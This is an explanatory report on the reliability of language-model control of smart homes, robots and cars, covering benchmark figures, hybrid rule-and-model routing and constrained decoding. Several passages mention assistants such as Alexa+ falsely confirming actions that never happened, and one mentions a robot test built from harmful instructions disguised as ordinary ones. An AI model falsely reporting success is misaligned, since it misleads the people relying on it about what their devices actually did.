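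No one seems to have published comparable data on how often the old assistants carried out ordinary household commands, either. Jain told The Verge that his research had found newer smart-home assistants less reliable than the old ones, but the article gives no figures. The comparison therefore rests on accounts from people who gave the same command in the same house before and after the upgrade, such as Tuohy with the fan and Roose with the alarm. Their accounts show that some households lost commands that had worked for years, but the number of households is unknown.

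With Pogue's permission, Amazon's engineers searched his whole history of exchanges with Alexa+ for the causes of his trouble. Using similar records from many consenting households, the company could probably count how often commands succeed, how often people repeat them straight away, and how often Alexa+ reports success when the device never responded.

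## What tests and deployments of robots and cars show

To switch on a fan, a language model only has to send the right message, because the fan's electronics carry out the command. A model that controls a robot may also have to determine where the robot's hand goes and when it closes. In the 2026 trials, success rates ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the task and how much of the movement the model had to produce.

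### From instruction to movement

In the arrangement closest to a home assistant, the model calls on a set of fixed skills. *Butter-Bench* (2025), a test from the company Andon Labs, gave models a robot vacuum cleaner with tools for driving a set distance, turning, docking, taking a photo, going to a point on a map and messaging people on Slack. The model chose which tools to call and in what order, while ordinary software controlled the wheels.

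A model can also write the control program. Google DeepMind (2025) said its Gemini Robotics-ER model can handle every step from perception to planning and writing code, with two to three times the success rate of the general-purpose Gemini 2.0. Engineers can read and test such a program before a robot runs it, which they can't do with movements that a model generates while the robot is moving.

Models have become faster at getting robots to work. In August 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, asked employees who were not robotics experts to get an off-the-shelf robot dog to do a series of tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do them alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. In June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on the tasks the participants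 had completed. This result does not measure how reliably the robot keeps working afterwards.

A vision-language-action model is a single neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements, without a separate program. Google DeepMind (2025) extended this design in Gemini Robotics 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it moves. When asked to sort laundry by colour, it first reasons that white clothes go in the white bin, then plans to pick up the red sweater.

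Since September 2026, general-purpose language models have been doing this job too. The model receives camera images, outputs a command for a small movement, and repeats the process with new images. Anthropic found that success depends heavily on how engineers connect the model to the robot. Models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but they can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise an already trained controller.

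### The layers that stay

Even a model that steers an arm from moment to moment usually commands only the gripper's position. Conventional software then calculates the joint angles needed to put the gripper there (inverse kinematics). Speed is one reason for this split. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second. The model was too slow, and the run lasted five seconds.

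Other layers are there for safety. Google DeepMind's March 2025 post lists classic safety measures such as avoiding collisions, limiting contact force and keeping a moving robot balanced. Its model can connect to low-level controllers that do these things for each type of robot. Industrial robots also have an emergency stop, which halts the machine whatever the software is doing. When Google extended its models to whole humanoid bodies in July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) still described traditional physical safety measures alongside the newer AI ones.

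These layers limit the damage a wrong movement can do, but they don't correct the movement. A force limit can keep a robot from crushing a worker's hand, but it won't stop the robot from gently putting the wrong part in the box.

In the AI layer, the model itself refuses dangerous requests. In November 2026, Google released a test of this with hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The article notes that 99.5% is Argon's score, not that of Gemini Robotics 2.5, which moved the robot's arms in Google's factory trial.

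### 96% at Mercedes-Benz

The best-known result from a real workplace comes from a trial in which Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a 96% success rate on 10 November 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) calls the project a proof of concept.

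Each robot took loose metal brackets from a bin in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the overall job, and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands.

If the 96% refers to single picks and a shift has 1,000 of them, 40 will fail. This table shows how that compares with better rates over eight hours, assuming that failures are independent:

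| Success rate per pick | Failures in 1,000 picks | Average time between failures | Ten-bracket sets with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 40 | 12 minutes | 66% |
| 99% | 10 | 48 minutes | 90% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 8 hours | 99% |

A robot with a 96% success rate would need someone to step in every 12 minutes unless it could correct itself. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) quotes an online commenter who likewise said that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line.

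But the figure may not refer to single picks. If a success meant a complete set of ten brackets, each pick would have to work about 99.6% of the time, and a shift would have about four failures. 凤凰网科技 also notes that Google did not give the number of attempts, the duration or the line speed. The number of attempts matters because a robot that succeeded 24 times out of 25 would have scored 96%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%. With 960 successes out of 1,000, the range would be 95% to 97%.

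The type of failure also matters, and the 96% figure doesn't show it. A robot that drops a bracket loses a few seconds if it notices and tries again, but a wrong bracket placed in the right container can travel down the line until a worker tries to fit it.

### General-purpose models in control of a robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

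Those totals combine tasks the models have mastered with tasks they can't do at all. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, which leaves 21 in the other 60 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry reached the washing machine.

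A robot that can always play the piano but never load the laundry is at least predictable, like a home assistant that fails on one known command. But ten successes in a row on a task are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Scores are lower on real robots. In Ember-0, a test run by the robotics company XDOF, a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times, and people label the steps, failed grasps and collisions. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, two tasks that no AI had managed before. Models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 earlier valid attempts.

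How often a robot succeeds depends heavily on how much precision the task requires. In a September demonstration that 机器之心 describes, GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Google's models showed a similar spread in July. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's figures for Gemini Robotics 2, which succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in. It picked things up from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. These differences aren't apparent from a spoken command. "Change the bulb" sounds like one job, but the robot might well remove the old bulb and then fail to fit the new one.

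A robot can also fail when all its movements work. In *Butter-Bench*, the model's overall job was to pass the butter, which meant finding the right package, noticing that someone had moved, and waiting for that person to confirm the pickup. Driving and docking were fixed skills, but the best model of 2025 completed only 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%. Those models are old now, and the perfect navigation scores in Artificial Analysis' simulation suggest that newer ones would do better, at least at navigating.

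Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% over the next three months. Language models now rank first and second in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. If the pace holds, Playground expects the top system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each.

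A kitchen robot that just met an 80% success threshold would drop, misplace or abandon one dish in five, though the threshold is reasonable for measuring progress in research.

### Conventional automation on the same robot

Few trials compare a language model with conventional robot software on the same tasks. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), from the data company Toloka, describes one. Toropov used a two-armed Trossen robot, kept its existing controller, and changed only the software that decided where the grippers should go. The easier test had one object and one container. The harder one had three objects and two containers, and the robot had to put a named object in the correct container. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

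For the conventional version, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that detected the objects, built a three-dimensional map of the scene and planned a path. The program succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. When GPT-6 Astra instead controlled the robot directly from the camera images, it succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes. The true rates are uncertain because there were only 20 harder scenes, but the difference between 6 successes and 18 is too large to attribute to chance.

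The conventional program was good at finding the right object, but it failed on unusual shapes, such as clamps, because it needed a rule for every case and nobody had anticipated them all. Old voice assistants had the same weakness with unexpected phrasings.

In a third version, GPT-6 Astra chose among predefined movements based on text descriptions, much as Alexa does with the robot vacuum in Yoshitake's post. It succeeded in only 25% of the easier scenes, and Jev, a classifier model, succeeded in none. A fixed list works well for a lamp because "on" means the same thing every time, but a grasp has to fit an object that may lie at any angle, so a short list of movements can leave out the one the robot needs.

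Conventional automation can probably pick more than the 30% of parts picked correctly in Toropov's test. The model wrote that program in a couple of evenings, whereas several engineers would once have spent months writing and correcting one. Factories also avoid much of the difficulty by delivering each part to the robot in the same position, so that it can repeat one programmed movement. A language model would add little there and could easily make the line less dependable, but it has more to offer when the robot has to pick loose brackets from a bin.

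Direct control was also slow and expensive. Toropov had to adjust the set-up for the model's delays, and each attempt cost about $5, or $5,000 for a shift of 1,000 picks. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published at MIT, also lists the delay between commands as a limitation. It says that robots controlled by a language model may be less reliable than established systems, which matters most where safety is at stake, but predicts that engineers will overcome both problems.

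### Failures with no earlier success

When Alexa+ fails to cancel an alarm, the household has lost something that used to work. Most of the robot results can't show a loss of that kind. Google's figures for Gemini Robotics 2.5, as 智东西 reports them, include tasks on which the previous model always failed:

| Task | Previous model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
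| Take down a hanging mug and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Brush rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

Programmers had no dependable rules for these tasks and no earlier system did them reliably, so the 52% score is not a step backward, as it would be for a light switch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer explains that robots learn such tasks from demonstration. A person steers the robot through the task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. The designer had expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but more video demonstrations were enough.

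A robot's 61% and a home assistant's 95% therefore measure different things. The robot's score shows how much of a new job it can do. To show how much reliability is lost by switching to a language model, a trial needs to run both the old and new versions many times on a job that the older software already did well, such as driving to a charging dock or moving a part between two fixed points.

### What an assistant in a car may control

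Cars have long had working voice commands, with set phrases for changing the temperature or calling someone. Carmakers were cautious about handing those commands to a language model.

When Tesla put the chatbot Grok in its cars in July 2025, it told owners in the release notes that Grok did not issue commands to the car and that the existing voice commands were unchanged. That December, an update let Grok add and edit navigation destinations. A Tesla that is steering itself follows the route to the set destination, so Grok can now change where the car drives.

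The limits on Waymo's assistant are less certain. In December 2025, the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found instructions for an unreleased Gemini-based assistant in the code of Waymo's robotaxi app. The assistant could adjust the temperature, lighting and music, but its listed functions did not include changing the route, moving the seats or opening the windows. Waymo had not said that these actions were prohibited. The limits are inferred from the list, and Waymo could add functions at any time.

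Leaving a function out of the software is a stronger limit than instructing the model not to use it. If the software offers no way to change the route, the model can't change it, whatever a passenger says. But the model could still falsely confirm that the route had changed. Waymo's draft instructions addressed this by having the assistant reply to such requests that it couldn't do that yet.

Volkswagen announced in January 2024 that it was adding ChatGPT to its IDA voice assistant. IDA would still control the air conditioning, navigation and entertainment, and would pass ChatGPT only the requests it could not answer itself. ChatGPT would have no access to the vehicle's data.

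## Sending simple commands to fixed rules and the rest to a model

Volkswagen's division of work between IDA and ChatGPT is an example of hybrid routing, in which fixed rules handle some requests and a language model handles the others. The aim is to keep everyday commands as dependable as before without making people memorise phrases again. Designs differ mainly in how they route requests. A system can try the rules first, use a classifier to choose between the rules and the model, or send every request to the model, which calls fixed code for certain steps.

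### Rules first, with the model as fallback

Home Assistant offers this design as a setting called "prefer handling commands locally". With the setting on, the built-in agent, Assist, tries to handle each command before the model is called. Home Assistant's *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home* (2025) explains that its developers had noticed many easy commands going to language models, which was slow and wasted tokens.

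Assist compares the sentence with templates. Home Assistant's *Recognizing intents from user input* gives this example:

`(turn | switch) on [the] {area} lights`

Round brackets hold alternatives, square brackets hold optional words, and curly brackets mark a slot, in this case for the name of a room. "Switch on the kitchen lights" goes through these steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
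2. Home Assistant looks for a matching sentence trigger, which is a phrase the owner has written to start an automation. It finds none.
3. The template matches, and "kitchen" fills the area slot.
4. Fixed code turns on the lights in the kitchen.
5. The speaker reads out a prepared reply.

"It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" is also checked against the templates first, but none fits. The sentence then goes to the model, which has to infer that light would help, write the tool call and word the reply. Home Assistant notes that the model might first ask whether to turn on some lights.

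"Turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes" is close to the boundary between commands the rules can handle and those that need the model. The sample sentences in Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist* include "Turn off the lights in the living room in 5 minutes", but none that turns something on for a set time. If no template covers the duration, the fan command goes to the model, which may turn the fan on without scheduling it to turn off.

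The owner can prevent this by adding the sentence to Assist as a trigger for an automation. Sentence triggers accept a range of numbers, according to Home Assistant's *Conversation*, so one trigger could cover any duration from 1 to 60 minutes. The automation would turn the fan on, wait for that duration, and turn it off.

Templates are also easy to test. Home Assistant's *Intent matching test syntax* describes the project's test suite, in which a test fails if any template lacks a sample sentence that matches it. The tests also compare each spoken reply with the expected one, character for character.

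When Assist works alone, it answers "Sorry, I couldn't understand that" to a sentence that fits no template. Adding a model as a fallback removes this refusal, because the model then tries to interpret the sentence, even if it fits no template only because speech recognition garbled it. The model may repair the error, or it may operate a device based on a guess.

Using a model as a fallback also rules out a fast kind of speech recognition. Home Assistant's Speech-to-Phrase recognizes only a limited set of home commands and processes each in about 150 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. Home Assistant does not intend it for use with language models, because people can say anything to them. A home with a model as a fallback therefore needs open-ended speech recognition, even for "turn on the lights".

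### What the split saves

Let f be the share of requests that the rules match. The overall error rate is then:

$$e = f \times e_{\text{rules}} + (1-f) \times e_{\text{model on the rest}}$$

The table compares this design with a model that handles everything. All the error rates are invented.

| Design | Error on the easy 80% | Error on the other 20% | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first, then the model | 0.2% | 6% | 1.4% |
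| Model for everything | 3% | 6% | 3.6% |

A household that gives 20 commands a day would see about 99 failures a year with the first design and 263 with the second. Of those 99, 88 would come from commands sent to the model, so perfecting the rules would prevent only about 11.

The two designs differ only on the easy commands, so using rules for them reduces the overall error rate by f times the difference between the two designs' error rates on those commands. Here, that is 0.8 × 2.8, or about 2.2 percentage points. The reduction shrinks as models improve. If a model failed on only 0.2% of the easy commands, the rules would no longer make the assistant more accurate, although they might still make it faster and cheaper. The best models in *SMH-Bench* still failed on 5% to 6% of single commands in mid-2026, though some of those commands were harder than usual.

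The last term of the formula is easy to get wrong. A company that tested its model on all requests would measure an error rate of 3.6%. If it used that figure for the 20% of requests that reach the model, it would predict an overall error rate of 0.9% instead of 1.4%. The model's error rate is higher on those requests because the rules handle the easy ones.

The rules' error rate also has to include sentences they match wrongly. Suppose a template accepts any words as an item for the shopping list. "Add whatever I need for pancakes to my shopping list" fits it, so the list gains the entry "whatever I need for pancakes". A language model might have added flour and eggs, but it never receives the sentence because the rules have already handled it. Home Assistant warns that such open slots can capture more text than expected. Looser templates match more requests but also make more of these mistakes.

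### A classifier that picks the path

In the second design, a classifier determines where each request goes. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) studies such a classifier in Wactorz, an open-source home-automation program. A language model gives each request one of four labels: immediate device control, management of Home Assistant (such as listing the devices), a rule that should keep running, or anything else. The label determines which part of the program handles the request.

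Claude Sonnet 5 labeled 94.4% of 36 test requests correctly. Qwen3.5 4B, which can run at home, scored 91.7%, ahead of the hosted Claude Haiku 4.5 at 80.6%. The smallest Qwen model scored 50.0%.

Even 94.4% accuracy may be too low, since it means 2 of 36 requests (5.6%) were routed wrongly. If a wrong route always led to failure, routing alone would cause more failures than the hypothetical model that handled every request. But 36 requests are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 19%.

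Kasnesis and colleagues also saw a request misrouted in a real installation. Someone asked the assistant to turn off the living-room lights in two minutes. The version that used a large hosted model for every step classified the request as conversation, and nothing happened. Two versions with a local classifier handled it correctly.

A single label also doesn't suit a request with two parts. Under Wactorz's instructions, the classifier should choose "other" if a request mixes device control with something unrelated, which sends the whole request to the conversation path. Gemini for Home's trouble with sentences that involve both a light and a weather forecast looks similar, though the cause may be different.

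Sending a command down the wrong path does less damage if both paths can carry it out. In *AdaHome* they can, because one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, classifies each command and handles both paths. It sorts commands into direct ("Turn on bedroom light"), indirect ("The room is too hot") and ambiguous ("I want to relax"). For a direct command, the model writes the device settings immediately. For the others, it first writes a very short draft of its reasoning, and if the command was ambiguous, the system asks the user to confirm the plan.

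AdaHome's researchers rebuilt three earlier systems with the same small model and gave all four the same 30 direct commands:

| System | Correct | Switched on something extra | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaHome | 86.7% | 0% | 10.5 seconds |
| SAGE | 63.3% | 2.2% | 18.0 seconds |
| Sasha | 56.7% | 0% | 15.1 seconds |
| Harmony | 41.1% | 37.8% | 28.8 seconds |

Harmony reasons about every request, and the researchers attribute its high rate of false positives (extra devices switched on) to this, because the model read too much into plain instructions. Reasoning helped with ambiguous commands, where Harmony scored 92.2% to AdaHome's 88.9%. These results are good evidence for keeping a small model from reasoning about plain commands, but they don't show how much fixed rules would add, because AdaHome had no path that used them. There is still a good reason to try fixed rules, since turning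 on a light takes ten seconds on a computer that costs £200 to £300.

AdaHome's classifier was right only 75.6% of the time. The researchers conclude that its mistakes affect efficiency more than correctness, because a direct command sent to the reasoning path by mistake usually still works but takes longer. But an ambiguous command mislabeled "indirect" skips the confirmation, which they describe as a safeguard for operations such as unlocking a door, so that mistake could be much more serious than a delay.

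*Trail*, a paper by other researchers, tested AdaHome's design more strictly and scored it at only 30.6% and 32.9% on two sets of requests. These figures aren't comparable with the 86.7% from the original test, which used one home with 12 devices. *Trail* rebuilt the design with a different model and tested it in 100 homes. Many of its requests combined several commands or required a refusal, and a request failed if any part was wrong.

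Routing can also depend on how harmful a mistake would be. In *Lighthouse*, Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot for civil rights archives in South Carolina. A language model drafts an answer, then the system rates its confidence in the draft and uses a list of sensitive keywords to rate the question's risk. If the risk is high or the confidence is low, the system switches to a rule-based component with answers that experts have prepared.

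On 50 factual questions, the rules alone came closest to the reference answers, the hybrid came second, and the language models alone did worse. But the researchers had set up the rules with questions from the same prepared collection, so the test shows that rules do well on questions someone has anticipated.

In a home, routing by risk would send "unlock the front door" to fixed rules even if the model understood it perfectly. The system would have to rate the risk before the model could call any tool, because a home system can't take back an unlocked door the way a chatbot can discard a draft answer.

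### A model that hands steps to fixed scripts

In the third design, the model interprets every request, but fixed code carries out certain steps from start to finish. Home Assistant's tools for language models already work partly like this. According to *AI agents for the smart home* (Home Assistant, 2024), they build on Assist, and owners can add their own intents in a settings file or in Python.

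An owner could add an intent with a script that runs a fan for a given time. If someone says "it's steamy in here, give the fan a quarter of an hour", the model only has to choose the intent and supply "bathroom fan" and 15. The script turns the fan on, waits and turns it off. The model might still choose the wrong fan or never call the script, but it can no longer leave out the step that turns the fan off.

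Wactorz does something similar for automations. A model can write a small program for each one, but the software first looks for a ready-made recipe. In the live trial, Kasnesis and colleagues found that several requests matched a recipe and so skipped the code-writing model, whose step was the one on which models differed most clearly. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on all 50 programming tasks, while Gemma4 26B, the best local model overall, succeeded on 80%.

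New programs also failed for reasons unrelated to the model. In two cases, the generated code was correct, but a Wactorz function always returned an empty record, so a program meant to count events would have stayed at zero. A developer testing a recipe once could have found the fault before any household relied on it.

The script can also run the whole conversation and call the model only at set points. *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (Sharma, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this approach with nine children at a robotics summer camp. A fixed script asked about their goals and plans. After each open-ended answer, a language model decided whether the child had said enough and, if not, wrote a follow-up question.

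The script guaranteed that every topic came up in the right order, and the follow-ups drew out fuller answers about goals and activities. But some follow-ups were repetitive or didn't fit what the child had said, and the children became less engaged. For a home assistant, this arrangement would suit a task with a known sequence, such as setting an alarm, where the script could require a time and AM or PM before acting.

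### Where the two systems meet

A hybrid can fail even when its rules and its model both work. In Home Assistant, this can happen after the model asks a follow-up question. *Anthropic*, Home Assistant's guide to using Claude models, says that sentence triggers don't run on the user's reply. This makes sense for a reply like "yes" or "the bedroom one", which only the model can interpret. But the user may ignore the question and give a plain command that a sentence trigger would normally handle.

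In the forum thread *Voice Pipeline, command isn't processed locally*, a user called Tobias reported that some commands went to the model even though Assist could handle them. Another user worked out a likely reason. If the model's last reply contains a question, the device starts listening again and skips the local commands. "Turn off the light" can then be handled locally or by the model depending on the previous reply, and someone who interrupts that reply may not know it contained a question.

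This is worse if the owner has not allowed the model to control devices. As a user points out in *“Prefer handling commands locally” during continued conversation*, a plain command in the middle of a conversation then goes to a model that can't carry it out.

A fallback design isn't automatically faster, as two user reports show. One user asked for the attic temperature and got a correct answer at once from Assist alone. With a model added and local handling switched on, the answer took 30 seconds and was wrong (*Conversation agent ignoring "Prefer handling locally"*). Another user found that switching on local handling raised the response time from about 2.5 seconds to about 52 (*Why "Prefer handling commands locally" increases the time from ~2.5s to ~52s?*). These are single cases with no established cause.

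Context can also get lost between the two systems. Home Assistant's developers found that the model needed a record of what the rules had just done, so they gave it the shared history. If someone says "Add milk to my shopping list", Assist's rules carry out the command. "Add rice" then goes to the model, which can use the earlier command to pick the right list.

Sharing in the other direction is harder, because a template matches only the current sentence. Suppose someone in the kitchen has been talking to the model about the bedroom lights and then says "set lights to red". Assist has a template for that sentence which applies to the speaker's room, so the kitchen lights would turn red.

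People can often hear which system replied. An owner can tell the model to talk like Super Mario, but commands that Assist handles still get a plain reply. Home Assistant's *Create a personality with AI* advises owners to turn off local handling if the assistant must never break character, for example when it plays Santa Claus, though this makes the assistant less dependable. Hearing the difference is also useful, because a plain, prepared reply comes from fixed code and is less likely to be a false confirmation.

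Both halves also need maintenance. Volunteers write Home Assistant's templates for dozens of languages, and owners add their own sentences and alternative names for their devices. Someone also has to keep the model's instructions and tool descriptions up to date, and the provider may retire the model. When Anthropic does this, Home Assistant asks the owner to choose a replacement. Letting the model's tools use the same intents as the templates saves some of this work, because both paths then share the code that operates the devices.

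Large companies have found the combination difficult too. 9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri* reports that Apple planned to merge Siri's existing deterministic systems with a new generative layer, but had to scrap its first attempt and start over. Apple was then reportedly aiming to release the new version in spring 2026. The article describes Alexa+ as a hybrid as well, and quotes Amazon executives who admitted it still had "edges to sand". Neither case shows which part was at fault, but keeping some deterministic software in a product is clearly not enough to make it as reliable as the old system.

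Households can avoid automatic routing by choosing which system handles each command. Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 11* (2025) describes support for several wake words and assistants in one home, so one wake word could send commands to the fixed rules and another to the model. Google similarly offers Gemini for Home for everyday commands and Gemini Live for longer conversations. A person who picks the wrong assistant can usually tell and try the other, but they have to remember which one does what.

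## Restricting what the model can output

In a hybrid system, the language model still writes the tool call for every request that the rules can't match. Constrained decoding restricts that call as the model writes it, by blocking every token that a given grammar or list does not allow, so the finished call can name only devices and operations that exist. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that OpenAI's interface and several common programs for running open models have this built in.

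### Blocking tokens one at a time

Suppose someone says "dim the balcony light to 50%". After the text `balcony.light.`, a grammar built from the device registry might allow `turn_on()`, `turn_off()`, or `set_brightness()` with a whole number from 0 to 100 in the brackets. The model also gives some probability to names that other software uses and this light does not. With invented probabilities, and treating each name as one token, the step looks like this:

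| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | After blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| set_brightness | 50% | Yes | 80% |
| dim | 30% | No | 0% |
| turn_off | 10% | Yes | 16% |
| set_level | 7.5% | No | 0% |
| turn_on | 2.5% | Yes | 4% |

The software sets the probability of each blocked token to zero. It then divides the other probabilities by their total, here 62.5%, so that they add up to 100% again. This last step is renormalisation. If $Z$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens, an allowed token $s$ gets

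$$p_C(s) = \frac{p(s)}{Z}$$

After `set_brightness`, the grammar allows only an opening bracket, a number in the range and a closing bracket. Unless the model runs out of tokens before it finishes, the result is a call that other software can parse, containing only listed names and values.

Restricting the output helps a model that often gets the form wrong. In examples from *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), a model called a function that did not exist and, in another call, capitalized an argument name incorrectly. The constraint corrected both calls.

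But blocking can also hide a mistake. When *Trail* tried "set the balcony light to 150%" on three sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest wrote 150, which any later range check would reject. If a grammar had restricted the output to the allowed range, a model that writes numbers digit by digit could have written 15, been blocked from adding a third digit, and closed the bracket. The light would then go to 15%, which would pass any range check.

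### Valid calls that do the wrong thing

The guarantee covers the form of the call and the values on the list, but not whether the call is what the person wanted.

*Trail*'s example home has one light in the living room and another on the balcony. When asked to "turn off the light", all three sizes of Qwen2.5 turned off the one in the living room. That call satisfies any grammar built from the registry, but the request doesn't specify which light the person meant. When asked to secure the front door for the night, the largest of the three unlocked it and then locked it again. A grammar would allow both calls because the lock supports both operations.

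A valid call can also come at the wrong time, such as when someone says "turn off the heating when I leave" and the model turns it off at once. A schema can require a time or a condition, but it can't ensure that the model fills in the right one.

A call can also be valid but fail because it omits an optional field. One of the valid calls that failed in the diffusion-model paper left out arguments that the schema did not require. If a fan's tool has an optional duration, a call that omits it and leaves the bathroom fan running indefinitely is also valid.

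A model that already writes well-formed calls therefore gains little. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this on a standard test of tool calls. Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and adding the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

### Why the list needs a "none"

If someone asks for the bedroom air conditioner and the home has none, the system should do nothing and say so. A grammar that lists only real devices makes that response impossible. The model has to choose a listed device, so it may change the living-room thermostat instead.

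Adding "none" to the list makes refusal possible, but it doesn't restore the model's willingness to use it. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen3 models the same 200 queries twice, once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once with ten unsuitable ones. The instructions told the models to answer "None" if nothing fitted. Lee compared free answers of up to 256 tokens with answers restricted to the ten names plus "None". These are the changes in English, in percentage points:

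| Model | Correct refusals | Correct tool choices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | −8.8 | +59.6 |

The restriction made the models better at picking a tool but worse at declining to pick one. Most of the 4B model's gain in tool choices came from cutting the answer off after one line, which added 53.7 points before the list was applied. Longer answers may have mentioned several tools, and Lee scored such answers as wrong.

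One likely reason for the lost refusals is that the restricted model can decline only by beginning with "None". A free model can also write "The answer is None" or first explain why no tool fits. If the restricted model would normally begin a refusal with some other word, the name of a tool may be its most probable remaining option.

With the list, 698 refusals became correct compared with one-line answers without a list, but 545 of those replaced answers that could not be interpreted. So the restriction mostly made the output interpretable rather than improving the decision. Lee tested no model larger than 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so stronger models may lose less. But this is about the size that people run on their own hardware at home.

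### Where the blocked probability goes

Renormalising can also favour an action to which the model gave a very low probability. In the example of the missing bedroom air conditioner, the bedroom might have only a lamp and the living room only a thermostat. In this invented case, the model begins with "bedroom" 90% of the time and "living room" 10% of the time. After "bedroom", it names the air conditioner 98% of the time and the lamp 2% of the time. After "living room", it always names the thermostat.

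| Valid choice | Model's own probability | Scaled up in proportion | With token-by-token blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom lamp | 1.8% | 15% | 90% |
| Living-room thermostat | 10% | 85% | 10% |

The software allows "bedroom", which the model gives a 90% probability, because a valid output can start with that word. It blocks the air conditioner only at the next token, when the lamp is the only option left. The lamp, which was the model's least likely valid choice, therefore becomes the most likely output.

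*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) shows the same effect with three-digit strings of 0s and 1s that must contain exactly one 1. A model with no preference should produce each of 001, 010 and 100 a third of the time, but blocking produces 100 half the time and the others a quarter of the time each. The distortion grows as the options become more lopsided. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a string that should appear one time in 17 appears half the time.

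Researchers have developed ways to sample closer to the right proportions, though Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick note that exact sampling is impractical. In the bedroom example, even a system that sampled exactly would change the thermostat most of the time, when the right response was to do nothing.

The share of probability that the software had to block is a more useful signal. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the remaining share the feasible mass. In the example, the feasible mass falls to 2% after "bedroom", which is good evidence that the model would otherwise have written something the home doesn't have. Renormalising discards that evidence. In an exploratory analysis, Janghoon Lee found that the blocked share did not predict lost refusals below about 48%, but predicted them strongly above that.

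### Whether a fixed format harms reasoning

Blocking tokens might also interfere with how a model works out its answer. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in a format such as JSON, a standard way of writing structured data as text. Claude 3 Haiku solved 86.5% of school mathematics problems in ordinary text and 87.0% in JSON when it chose the structure itself, but only 23.4% when the instructions prescribed the fields.

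Some of the harm came from the order of the fields. On a word puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo in its JSON setting always put the answer before the reasoning, so it answered without working anything out first. Tasks that only required picking from a list often went better with the format, and choosing a lamp from the registry looks more like those tasks.

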